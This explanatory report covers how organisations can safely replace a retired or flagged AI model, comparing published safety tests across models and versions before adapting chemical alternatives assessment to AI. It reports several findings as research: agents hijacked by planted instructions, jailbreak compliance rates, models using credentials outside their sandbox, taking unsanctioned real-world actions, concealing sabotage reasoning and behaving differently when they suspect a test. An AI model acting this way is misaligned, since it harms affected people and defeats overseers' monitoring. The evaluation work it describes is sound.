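Few developers mention any test when they migrate, but Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe in detail how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku. Verint's system answers questions for call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the models that pass internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. Eleven did.
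2. Drop any that can't reliably produce the required output format. Two of OpenAI's open-weight models failed. A Qwen model passed after the team added examples to its prompt.
3. Run the rest on test questions. Count how often each one says it doesn't know, and compare its correctness with the old model's.
4. Drop any that are slower, less accurate or much more likely to say they don't know. The team also dropped three models because it couldn't be confident that they were better than the old one.
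5. Check the style of the answers, revise the prompt if necessary and test again.
6. Choose the models that cover every region and feature at the best price and quality. Verint chose the smaller of two Qwen models for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for jobs that involved files.

An AI model graded the answers in step 3, and the team checked a sample of its grades by hand. On Verint's own questions, the grader approved about 90% of correct answers but also 38% of incorrect ones. The team accounted for these error rates, which made the comparisons less precise but more trustworthy. The team also found that the old prompt worked about as well on Nova 2 Lite as several rewritten versions.

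The procedure compares totals and does not count negative flips. It treats the rate of wrong answers as a stand-in for harm, and it used only a few hundred questions. A harmful answer that occurred once in 1,000 chats would happen about 5,300 times a month, but a test of that size would miss it about three-quarters of the time.

Chishti and colleagues propose a workflow that would catch more of the serious failures. The deployer first sets a separate limit for each kind of failure, such as zero security violations. It then groups the tests by risk, runs each one several times and blocks the update if any group exceeds its limit. *RADE* (2026) recommends repeating a fixed set of requests after every update and inspecting each one whose outcome has changed, for example from referring a customer to a human to answering directly. A changed outcome may be an improvement, so it does not by itself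 count as a failure.

### Safety before and after a swap

Most studies of model swaps measure accuracy, task completion or format. Only a few compare safety before and after the swap. The most detailed of these, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), gave agents targets that were hard to reach honestly. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualified, and it could edit the other patients' records.

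One study tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, each with two versions of the instructions. The share of runs with a serious violation rose in four families and fell in five. Only two of these changes were clearly larger than chance would explain. The share rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Violations became less severe on average in three other families.

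These figures also set a minimum for the negative flip rate. GPT-5.1 committed violations in 5 runs and GPT-5.5 in 17. Even if GPT-5.5 failed in all five of the runs that GPT-5.1 did, and allowing for one run without a valid result, it committed violations in at least 11 of the runs that GPT-5.1 had completed safely, or about 15%. The scenarios were designed to tempt the agent, and AI models judged the results without human checks, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

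Other safety results are also mixed. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models gave harmful answers more often than their predecessors, while newer Pixtral and Qwen models did so less often. For GPT, the rate rose by 18% on prompts that included images but fell by 4% on text alone, so a deployer that tested only text would have seen an improvement. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that newer versions were safer in some model families, by varying amounts. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), swapping between models from three makers changed by only 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points how often an agent kept its rules under pressure.

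All four studies used invented test cases, and none followed a real deployer through a switch. Li and colleagues have published their scenarios, so a deployer could add cases from its own work, run both models on the full set and count the cases that only the new model handles unsafely. It has to collect the old model's answers before the maker retires that model.

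## Safety comparisons between rival AI systems, and their gaps

A deployer that has to replace a system quickly may not have time to run both models on its own cases, so it may rely on published comparisons. Some of these show very large differences in safety between models that do the same job.

### DeepSeek and its US rivals

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four US models. Some tests measured *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. CAISI found that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than agents running on leading US models. Hijacked agents in a simulated workplace sent phishing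 emails, ran malware and stole login details.

Other tests used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Given a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

How much these differences matter depends on how the system is used. An agent that reads email from strangers could encounter a hijacking attempt any day. An internal tool used by 30 accountants probably gets few malicious requests, so the gap between 94% and 8% adds little to its expected harm. The 12-fold difference in hijacking is also hard to judge without a base rate. DeepSeek's agents would follow planted instructions in 6% of attacks if the rate for US agents were 0.5%, but in 60% if it were 5%.

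Months earlier, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had found a similar weakness in an earlier version of R1, which blocked none of the 50 jailbreak prompts they tried, according to Fortune (2025). Fifty prompts are too few to measure a rare failure but enough to measure a common one. If the jailbreaks' true success rate were below about 94%, all 50 would succeed less than 5% of the time.

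### A mixed result for GLM-5.2

The most recent comparison is less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

For each model, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to develop new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed US models.

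GLM-5.2's misuse results were uneven too. It refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak, but never refused in 10 tasks that asked an agent to develop an exploit for a software flaw. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US ones.

A deployer that had concluded from the 2025 results that Chinese models are easy to hijack could have been badly wrong about GLM-5.2. A single safety score would be just as misleading, because GLM-5.2 did well on the risk that matters most for an email agent and poorly on some risks that matter more for a public chatbot.

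The clean result against public attacks should be read with caution, because those attacks were developed against other models. CAISI saw the same problem with an early update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new version resisted previously tested attacks much better than the old one, but attacks succeeded far more often when testers developed them for the new version. A deployer that tests an alternative only with the attacks that defeated the flagged system therefore gives the alternative an easier test.

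### Objections to CAISI's comparisons

The main objection to CAISI's method is that CAISI compared different kinds of product. For the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, it accessed the US models through hosted services, with the filters that ordinary customers get. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, and did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's hosted services. CAISI acknowledges that those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The DeepSeek tests also used locally run weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

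Part of the gap may therefore come from the filters. CAISI replies that its set-up matches what people get when they host these models themselves. The comparison therefore applies to a hospital that downloads GLM-5.2 and adds nothing, but not to one that adds its own filters or buys Z.ai's service. Filters probably don't explain the whole gap in the 2025 results, because one of the four US models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, and TechRepublic reports that US models complied with only 5% to 12% of harmful requests.

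The tests may also understate the danger of open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. But that danger exists whether or not a particular deployer adopts the model, so governments have more reason to weigh it than hospitals do.

The other objection is political. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 results, he said they made it clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. One of CAISI's measures was how often a model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which US models were unlikely to do more often than Chinese ones.

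This is a good reason to distrust the press release but a weaker one to distrust the numbers, since CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese companies, including a later finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute, another government body, provides some support for CAISI's findings on capability. It estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier (UK AISI), while CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of a US model released four months before it. Neither estimate covers safeguards.

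National priorities affect which comparisons exist. CAISI's headline figures combine the results of the US models, so they give little help to a deployer choosing between two US suppliers.

### Versions from the same maker

Differences between versions of one company's model can be as large as those between rivals. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement.

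That is a thirteenfold difference, about as large as the hijacking gap between DeepSeek and its US rivals, although the tests measured different things. A deployer that dropped Mythos 5 over this behaviour and compared only rival companies' models would have missed an obvious alternative from the same developer.

Replacing a model with a more capable one from the same maker can also raise risk. UK AISI gave Claude models a work history that already contained reasoning about sabotage. When a model continued the sabotage, UK AISI checked whether the model's private reasoning matched what it told the user. Mythos Preview presented its work as harmless while reasoning about sabotage in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two less capable models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The percentages exclude cases where a model stopped, so they don't measure how often each model would sabotage anything.

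### Models that suspect a test

All these rates come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended).

Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

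The published figures alone can't rule out that some of Mythos 5.2's improvement over Mythos 5 in the sandbox test would disappear in real use. Suppose Mythos 5.2 committed violations only in scenarios where it didn't suspect a test. If it suspected a test in 43% of scenarios, its violation rate in the rest would be 5.4%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%. If it suspected one in 96% of them, the rate in the rest would be about 78%. That is an extreme case and not an estimate, because neither the 43% nor the 96% comes from the sandbox test, and a model that considers the possibility of a test may not act on it.

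Models that suspect they are being tested can also behave worse. In July 2026 Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AISI cybersecurity test, for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

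Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Better training would be a reason to upgrade, but if the newer models were only better at recognising tests, upgrading might not reduce risk.

Recorded misbehaviour could fall from one version to the next partly because monitors catch less of it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

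Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether rival models from Anthropic and OpenAI recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to address this, because a model may suspect a test without saying so in writing. If a developer refuses that access, a low rate of stated suspicion is weak evidence that its model does not recognise tests.

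### Which interface, and which harm

A test of election information shows how much a ranking can depend on the details. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots common voter questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

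NPR covered the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic objected that the non-profit had done part of the research through an API, the interface developers use to connect their software to a model, so some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. The non-profit said it had checked Claude's API answers against those from the website and found them comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

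If Anthropic were right and the website's safeguards prevented more than a quarter of Claude's errors, Claude would move ahead of Copilot. The safeguards would have to prevent 70% of the errors to bring Claude level with ChatGPT. The non-profit's check suggests that the actual difference was small, though the non-profit has an interest in defending its own study. Anthropic's objection is irrelevant to a company that builds its own voter-information app through the API, because the app's users would get the API's answers.

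Rankings also depend on which harms a test counts. Only 5.9% of the answers on how to vote contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. If all errors count equally, a chatbot with many trivial errors could rank below one with fewer but more serious ones. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If only wrong answers count, failing to answer would improve a chatbot's score, even though the voter still doesn't know when to vote.

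NPR also ran its own test of whether five chatbots would suggest candidates. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI all eventually listed candidates for both an imaginary liberal voter and an imaginary conservative one, while Gemini declined throughout. ChatGPT was much better than Claude on voting rules but no better at staying neutral. NPR used only a few prompts about races in one state, so the test is an illustration and can't be used to rank the chatbots.

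### Failures that rivals share

Two AI systems can differ greatly in average safety and still share many failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of more accurate models were especially similar, even when the models came from different companies. A deployer that switches to the most accurate rival may therefore get many of the old system's mistakes again. Asking the rival to check the old system's work wouldn't reliably reveal these mistakes, because the two would often agree on the wrong answer.

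The questions were exam-style, and shared mistakes on exams don't prove shared safety faults. But evidence from other settings also suggests that rival systems share faults. In an early 2024 test, four of five chatbots wrongly said voter registration in Nevada would close weeks before election day, though the state had allowed same-day registration since 2019 (Fortune, 2024). A user who switched from one of those four to another of the five at random would have had a 75% chance of getting the same wrong answer.

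The best evidence on security comes from a public competition in which more than 400 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports over 250,000 attempts and at least one success against every model. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer.

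The organisers then tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. A deployer that replaces a fairly robust model with a less robust one after an attack will therefore probably remain vulnerable to that attack and become vulnerable to others. Switching to a more robust model should protect the deployer from many of the known attacks.

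Rival systems also share weaknesses in their safeguards against misuse. *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Government Accountability Office in November 2026, found that testers could get past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tried: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

The UK institute found something comparable when it investigated Mythos 5. The invalid reasoning was particularly prominent in that model, but Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in other companies' models. A deployer that treated the incident as a problem only with Anthropic's models could have switched to another company's model with a milder form of the same fault.

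Overlap is greatest when two products use the same base model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are one underlying model with different safeguards. A shared base model can be harder to see in products from other companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that most relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a deployer comparing agents from four companies may be comparing only two models.

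### Which systems outsiders test

Comparisons cover only the systems and harms that someone has chosen to test. CAISI's published evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, covered capability, censorship and adoption but not hijacking or misuse (CAISI). Its first evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost (CAISI). About two months later, CAISI added some security and safeguard tests of DeepSeek V4 when it assessed GLM-5.2. A deployer that adopted V4 in May would have had a detailed official evaluation with no safety data.

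Makers don't always fill these gaps. Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on benchmarks of agent security or safeguards. Makers that do publish results choose which ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched US models about two months old on the capability benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but only a model about eight months old on the benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance. Makers can also choose safety tests on which their systems do well.

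The leading US companies get more outside testing, but often on terms they negotiated. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved. METR evaluated whether the model could automate AI research. That question is important for society, but the answer doesn't help a bank judge whether the model will mishandle a complaint.

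Two indexes show how uneven disclosure is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The indexes measure disclosure, not safety, so IBM's higher score doesn't mean its models are safer than xAI's. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. For most pairs of agents, then, a buyer could not have compared safety using public information.

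Deployers also create gaps in safety comparisons. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lets staff use two general-purpose chatbots, and some clinicians have used them for patient records. Its inspector general found that the department did not centrally evaluate prompts or answers, which limited its ability to monitor errors, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). If the department replaced one of these chatbots with a closely monitored product, recorded errors would probably rise even if patients were safer.

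### Incident counts without usage figures

Public incident databases can't make up for the lack of tests on their own. They show how often a system has been reported, mostly in news stories and voluntary reports, but working out a failure rate also requires knowing how much each system is used and what share of its failures people notice. Makers rarely publish usage figures, and the Transparency Index found that use after release was one of the subjects companies were most secretive about.

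The UK institute's cybersecurity test shows the same problem on a small scale. It reviewed 122 runs of one challenge by several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). These actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21%, and in one GPT-5.6 Sol run. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate can't be worked out from the count of 17 to 2, because it depends on how many runs the model had. One run would be 2% of 50 but 20% of 5.

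### Why an open company can look worse

A company's incident record also depends on how thoroughly it searches for incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. A fourth case was in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

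The wider search is reassuring, although Claude may have missed some cases when Anthropic used it to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan flagged. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would not give a useful failure rate, because the search deliberately included many transcripts in which the model may have had no internet access.

OpenAI has disclosed more incidents than Anthropic. By mid-October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Ranking companies' safety by the number of cases they disclose is unreliable. It would put OpenAI well behind Anthropic, and both behind any company that has published nothing, even though the two companies may define a reportable case differently and a silent company may have had no incidents, failed to look for them or kept them to itself.

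A maker's silence about serious incidents should reassure a buyer more if the buyer knows that the maker searches for them thoroughly and would probably publish what it found. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a maker has had a serious incident. If the maker had only a 20% chance of finding and publishing one, its silence lowers the buyer's estimate to 44%. If a thorough search and a willingness to publish raised that chance to 90%, its silence lowers the estimate to 9%.

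Disclosures are still evidence of danger, and a buyer shouldn't ignore them just because the company was honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the recent incident disclosures. Some of what those disclosures revealed probably applies to rivals too, since they train similar models and run similar tests. A buyer who reads them and raises its risk estimate only for Anthropic and OpenAI is assuming that other makers' models don't share the fault.

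## Alternatives assessment: the method, and how it would work for AI

A deployer that has to replace a system usually knows much more about some of its options than about others. Chemical manufacturers have the same problem, so regulators and researchers developed *alternatives assessment*, a step-by-step method for comparing a product of concern with its possible replacements before choosing one. *Chemical Alternatives Assessment* (Lu, Chen and Gao, 2026) traces the first national programme to 1994, when the EPA began vetting substitutes for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The EPA did not require a substitute to be free of risk. *The Right Tools for the Job* (Arnold, 2016) describes much the same standard two decades later, under which a substitute has to be less risky than the original and its users have to be able to manage the remaining risk.

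### Six components and thirteen steps

Jacobs and colleagues compared 20 frameworks from 1990 to 2014 and divided the work into six components:

- hazard: what harm a chemical can do
- exposure: how much of it reaches people and the environment, and how
- life cycle: harm at other stages, such as manufacture and disposal
- technical feasibility: whether the alternative does the job
- cost
- decision: how to weigh the other five against each other

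The US National Research Council's *A Framework to Guide Selection of Chemical Alternatives* (2014) arranges similar components into 13 steps. After someone identifies the chemical of concern, the organisation settles the scope, which covers whom to consult, what job the chemical does, which decision rules apply and how to handle missing data. The assessors then list alternatives, check that some are available and look up their physical properties, a quick step that can rule some out. Next, they assess hazards and exposure in detail and remove any option that isn't safer than the original.

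For the remaining options, the assessors ask whether harm might occur at another place or time. They can also do full studies of life cycle, performance and cost. The organisation then identifies the acceptable options, ranks them if necessary, makes the switch and watches for unintended effects. If no option is acceptable, researchers try to design a new one.

This order makes it harder to bend the rules, because the organisation sets them before it sees any results and rejects options that fail on safety before it considers price.

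The scope alone can decide the outcome. The council gives the example of a flame retardant from the PBDE family. If the concern is only that chemical, its relative decaBDE counts as an alternative, but not if the concern is the whole family. An AI deployer makes the same choice when it decides whether the flagged system is one vendor's chatbot or every product that uses the same base model.

Under the council's framework, an alternative counts as safer only if it causes no more of the harm that prompted the search and less harm overall. The council leaves each organisation to decide how much each kind of harm matters.

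### Where the frameworks disagree

No hazard appeared in all 20 frameworks that Jacobs and colleagues reviewed. Cancer and reproductive harm were each in 18, but only four covered ergonomic strain. Some workplace frameworks left out harm to wildlife, so a substitute chosen with them could protect workers but poison wildlife.

Several US frameworks compare hazards first and treat exposure as secondary, while European frameworks more often consider the two together. The argument for comparing hazards first is that if people use the substitute in the same way as the original, exposure will stay about the same, so a lower hazard means a lower risk. This argument fails when people use different amounts of the two chemicals. Arnold quotes a risk scientist on the choice between a little of a more dangerous chemical and a lot of a less dangerous one.

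The frameworks also combine results differently. A *sequential* method applies one criterion at a time and drops any option that fails it, which gives the earliest criteria the most influence. A *simultaneous* method considers several criteria together, so a strength can offset a weakness. Seven of the 20 frameworks specified no approach.

It is unclear how much these differences matter, and Jacobs and colleagues called for research on whether different frameworks lead to different choices. Lu and colleagues report that experts widely regard the council's framework as the "gold standard", but this reputation isn't evidence that its users make fewer regrettable substitutions.

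### Starting from the job

*Functional substitution* means asking what job a product does, and whether anyone needs that job done, before looking for a replacement. The National Research Council says that if a chemical performs no necessary function, a company can remove it and skip the formal assessment. How a buyer describes the job also affects which options the buyer considers.

Suppose a city runs a chatbot that tells residents which benefits they can claim. If the city describes the chatbot's job as "answering questions about benefits", it will probably buy another chatbot. Describing the job as "getting benefits to people who qualify" gives the city more options. It could simplify the rules, or use income records it already holds to write to people who seem to qualify, so that some residents wouldn't need to ask. Matching records creates its own risks, including privacy breaches and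 letters to the wrong people, so the city would have to assess that option too.

### How GreenScreen treats missing data

GreenScreen is a widely used method for scoring chemical hazards. Under Clean Production Action's *GreenScreen® for Safer Chemicals Hazard Assessment Guidance* (2026), assessors rate a chemical on 20 hazards, mostly as low, moderate or high. They combine 18 of these ratings into a *benchmark* from 1 (avoid) to 4 (prefer). A high rating for cancer or any of four other serious health hazards is enough for a 1. To get a 4, a chemical must rate low on almost every hazard.

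Missing data are common. By 2015 the US National Toxicology Program had completed two-year cancer studies on only about 600 of the tens of thousands of chemicals in use, according to Jacobs and colleagues. GreenScreen assessors must first try to fill in missing data with measurements from a similar chemical or with computer predictions. If that fails, they record a data gap rather than leave the box blank, which would mean that nobody has looked yet.

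Higher benchmarks require more data. In the previous version, which used the same scoring, a score of 3 required data on at least four of the five most serious health hazards (Clean Production Action, 2018). A chemical with too little data even for a 2 was "unspecified".

Suppose a chemical is low on every hazard except cancer and reproductive harm, for which there are no data. An assessor who ignored the gaps would give it a 4. GreenScreen caps the score at 2 and adds a label showing that missing data lowered it. The assessor also reports a worst-case score, which assumes the highest possible hazard wherever data are missing. Here that score is 1, so the reader learns that the chemical looks fairly good but could be among the worst.

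Under another rule, an assessor can justify a moderate or high rating by showing that a molecule has a structural feature linked to a particular harm, but the absence of such a feature is not enough to justify a low rating.

A scoring method can still miss harms it doesn't count. Companies replaced the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which, like the old ones, turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. GreenScreen added global warming to its list of hazards in April 2026, but for information only, so a chemical's effect on the climate still doesn't change its benchmark score.

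### Averages and worst scores

*Multi-criteria decision analysis* turns each result into a number and combines the numbers by an explicit rule. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. *Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)* scores a very high hazard as 0.1, a high hazard as 0.25, a moderate one as 0.6 and a low one as 1.0. Suppose chemical X has one very high hazard and three low ones, while chemical Y is moderate on all four. X looks safer if the scores are averaged (0.78 against 0.6 for Y), but Y looks safer if only the worst score counts (0.6 against 0.1 for X).

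The method in that paper uses both rules. It averages the scores for hazards that are mainly dangerous in combination, such as persistence and mobility in water, then takes the worst of the combined scores.

Taking the worst score also shows where more data would be useful. If an option has already failed on one harm, missing data on its other harms no longer matters. A deployer with a small testing budget should spend it on the options that have passed so far, because one bad result could still disqualify them.

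### Translating the components to AI

Applying these components to AI systems is a proposal, not an established procedure, and it works better for some components than for others.

| Component | Equivalent for an AI system | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | How often the system does each kind of harm in tests | No agreed list of harms |
| Exposure | Who uses it, for what, how often and with what permissions | Use changes once people get to know the system |
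| Life cycle | Harm outside ordinary use, such as errors left in records that the next system will read | Often appears after the choice is made |
| Technical feasibility | Whether it does the job with the deployer's own data and software | Prompts written for the old model can put a new one at a disadvantage |
| Cost | Price, integration, staff checks and the next migration | Prices and retirement dates change |
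| Decision | A rule for trade-offs and gaps, set in advance | The people at risk may have no say in it |

Without an agreed list of harms, suppliers can choose tests that favour them, but assessors don't need a complete list to begin. In chemicals policy, they did useful work for decades with lists that only partly overlapped. A deployer can write its own list from past complaints, the failures of similar systems and conversations with users. It should use the same list for every option.

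Changes after testing are harder to deal with. The deployer has to record exactly which version of a hosted model it tested, along with the prompt and filters. It then has to treat a new version as a new option with gaps in its test data until it has repeated at least the most important tests.

Risk also depends on use far more than the hazard-first frameworks account for. A model that sometimes invents dates is a nuisance when it drafts party invitations but dangerous when it tracks court deadlines. This is a good reason to follow the European practice of considering hazard and exposure together.

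The rule about family resemblance applies well to AI. If a product runs on the same base model as the flagged system, the deployer should suspect that it shares the failure until tests show otherwise, but a different base model is not evidence that a product is safe.

### The benefits chatbot

Suppose the city's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month, including 3,000 about whether someone qualifies for a benefit. A newspaper finds that 4% of the eligibility answers are wrong. The city considers five options: a repaired version of the chatbot, the same application with a rival model, another vendor's product on the same base model, a plain search tool for official web pages, and a staffed phone line.

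The city rates each option from 1 (low concern) to 3 (high concern) on five harms. For wrong advice, 1 means less than 1% of eligibility answers are wrong, 2 means 1% to 3%, and 3 means more than 3%. A question mark means nobody has tested the option for that harm.

| Option | Wrong advice | No usable answer | Errors in other languages | Leaks of personal data | Poor response to people in crisis | Average, gaps ignored | Average, gaps rated 3 |
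| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repaired chatbot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | **1.6** |
| Rival model | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | ? | **1.0** | 2.2 |
| Other vendor, same base model | 2 | 1 | ? | 1 | ? | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Search tool | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Phone line | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The repaired chatbot has a complete row because auditors examined it after the scandal. Officials have tried the rival only on eligibility questions in English. The phone line gets a 3 for unanswered questions because its staff can take only 3,000 calls a month.

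If the city ignores the gaps, the rival model ranks first, because its average of 1.0 comes from only two results and leaves out the three question marks. If the city counts each gap as a high concern, the rival ranks last and the repaired chatbot ranks first.

A sequential method could hide the gaps completely. If the city first kept only the options rated 1 for wrong advice, the rival and the search tool would remain. If it then rejected the search tool for leaving too many people without an answer, it would choose the rival without considering leaks or languages.

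Counting gaps as a concern has its own bias, because it favours the system with the most tests, and here the city tested that system because it had failed. The size of the penalty is also arbitrary. If each gap counts as 2, all three chatbots tie at 1.6. The city should therefore respond to the second ranking by testing the rival rather than rejecting it. If the rival then scored 1 for languages, 1 for leaks and 2 for people in crisis, its average would be 1.2 and it would beat the repaired chatbot.

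The city should spend less of its testing budget on the other vendor's product. That product uses the same base model as the repaired chatbot, so the city can provisionally use the chatbot's ratings in place of the two that are missing, much as a toxicologist borrows data from a similar chemical. Both products then average 1.6, so there is no clear safety reason to pay for the switch. The borrowed ratings could be wrong, because the vendor's prompts and filters are different.

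The best option may be missing from the table. The phone line can't handle all 10,000 questions, but it can handle the 3,000 about eligibility. The city could send those to staff and let a chatbot answer the rest, which are mostly about opening hours and forms.

### Tests that would fill the gaps

The city should test every option on the same tasks. It can draw them from past questions and ask a benefits specialist to write the correct answers before testing begins. The city has to test the repaired chatbot too, and the team repairing it should not see all the questions in advance, because a repair can correct the answers to the exact questions that the newspaper published and still fail on similar ones.

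Callers posing as residents can test the phone staff on the same cases, and volunteers can try to solve them with the search tool. The fairest way to compare all five options is by whether the resident ends up with the right answer, since the search tool only provides pages to read.

The tests also have to cover harms other than the one that first caused concern. For this city, they must include messages from people who are about to lose their homes, questions in the languages residents speak, and attempts to extract another person's details. If the new system reads documents that residents upload, the testers should upload some that contain hidden instructions.

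For each of these other harms, the city needs to decide how much worse a replacement may be than the repaired chatbot. Medical researchers call this limit a *non-inferiority margin*, and they set it before a trial so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. The new option passes only if testing shows that it is unlikely to be worse by more than the margin. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, because a very small test will almost never find one.

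Suppose the city allows the rival one more error than the repaired chatbot per 100 questions in other languages. It asks both systems 1,000 such questions. The rival gets 14 wrong that the chatbot gets right, and the chatbot gets 12 wrong that the rival gets right, so the rival is worse by 0.2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference goes up to about 1.2 points, which is above the one-point margin, so the rival hasn't passed. If the city asks 2,000 questions and those counts double to 28 and 24, the interval goes up to about 0.9 points and the rival passes.

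The city should require the replacement to be clearly better than the original chatbot on wrong eligibility advice, because one that was merely no worse would leave the problem in place.

Margins can also add up. If a deployer changes models every year, and each new model can pass its test while being one percentage point worse than the last, a harm that affected 2% of answers could affect 7% after five changes. A fixed upper limit on each harm prevents this.

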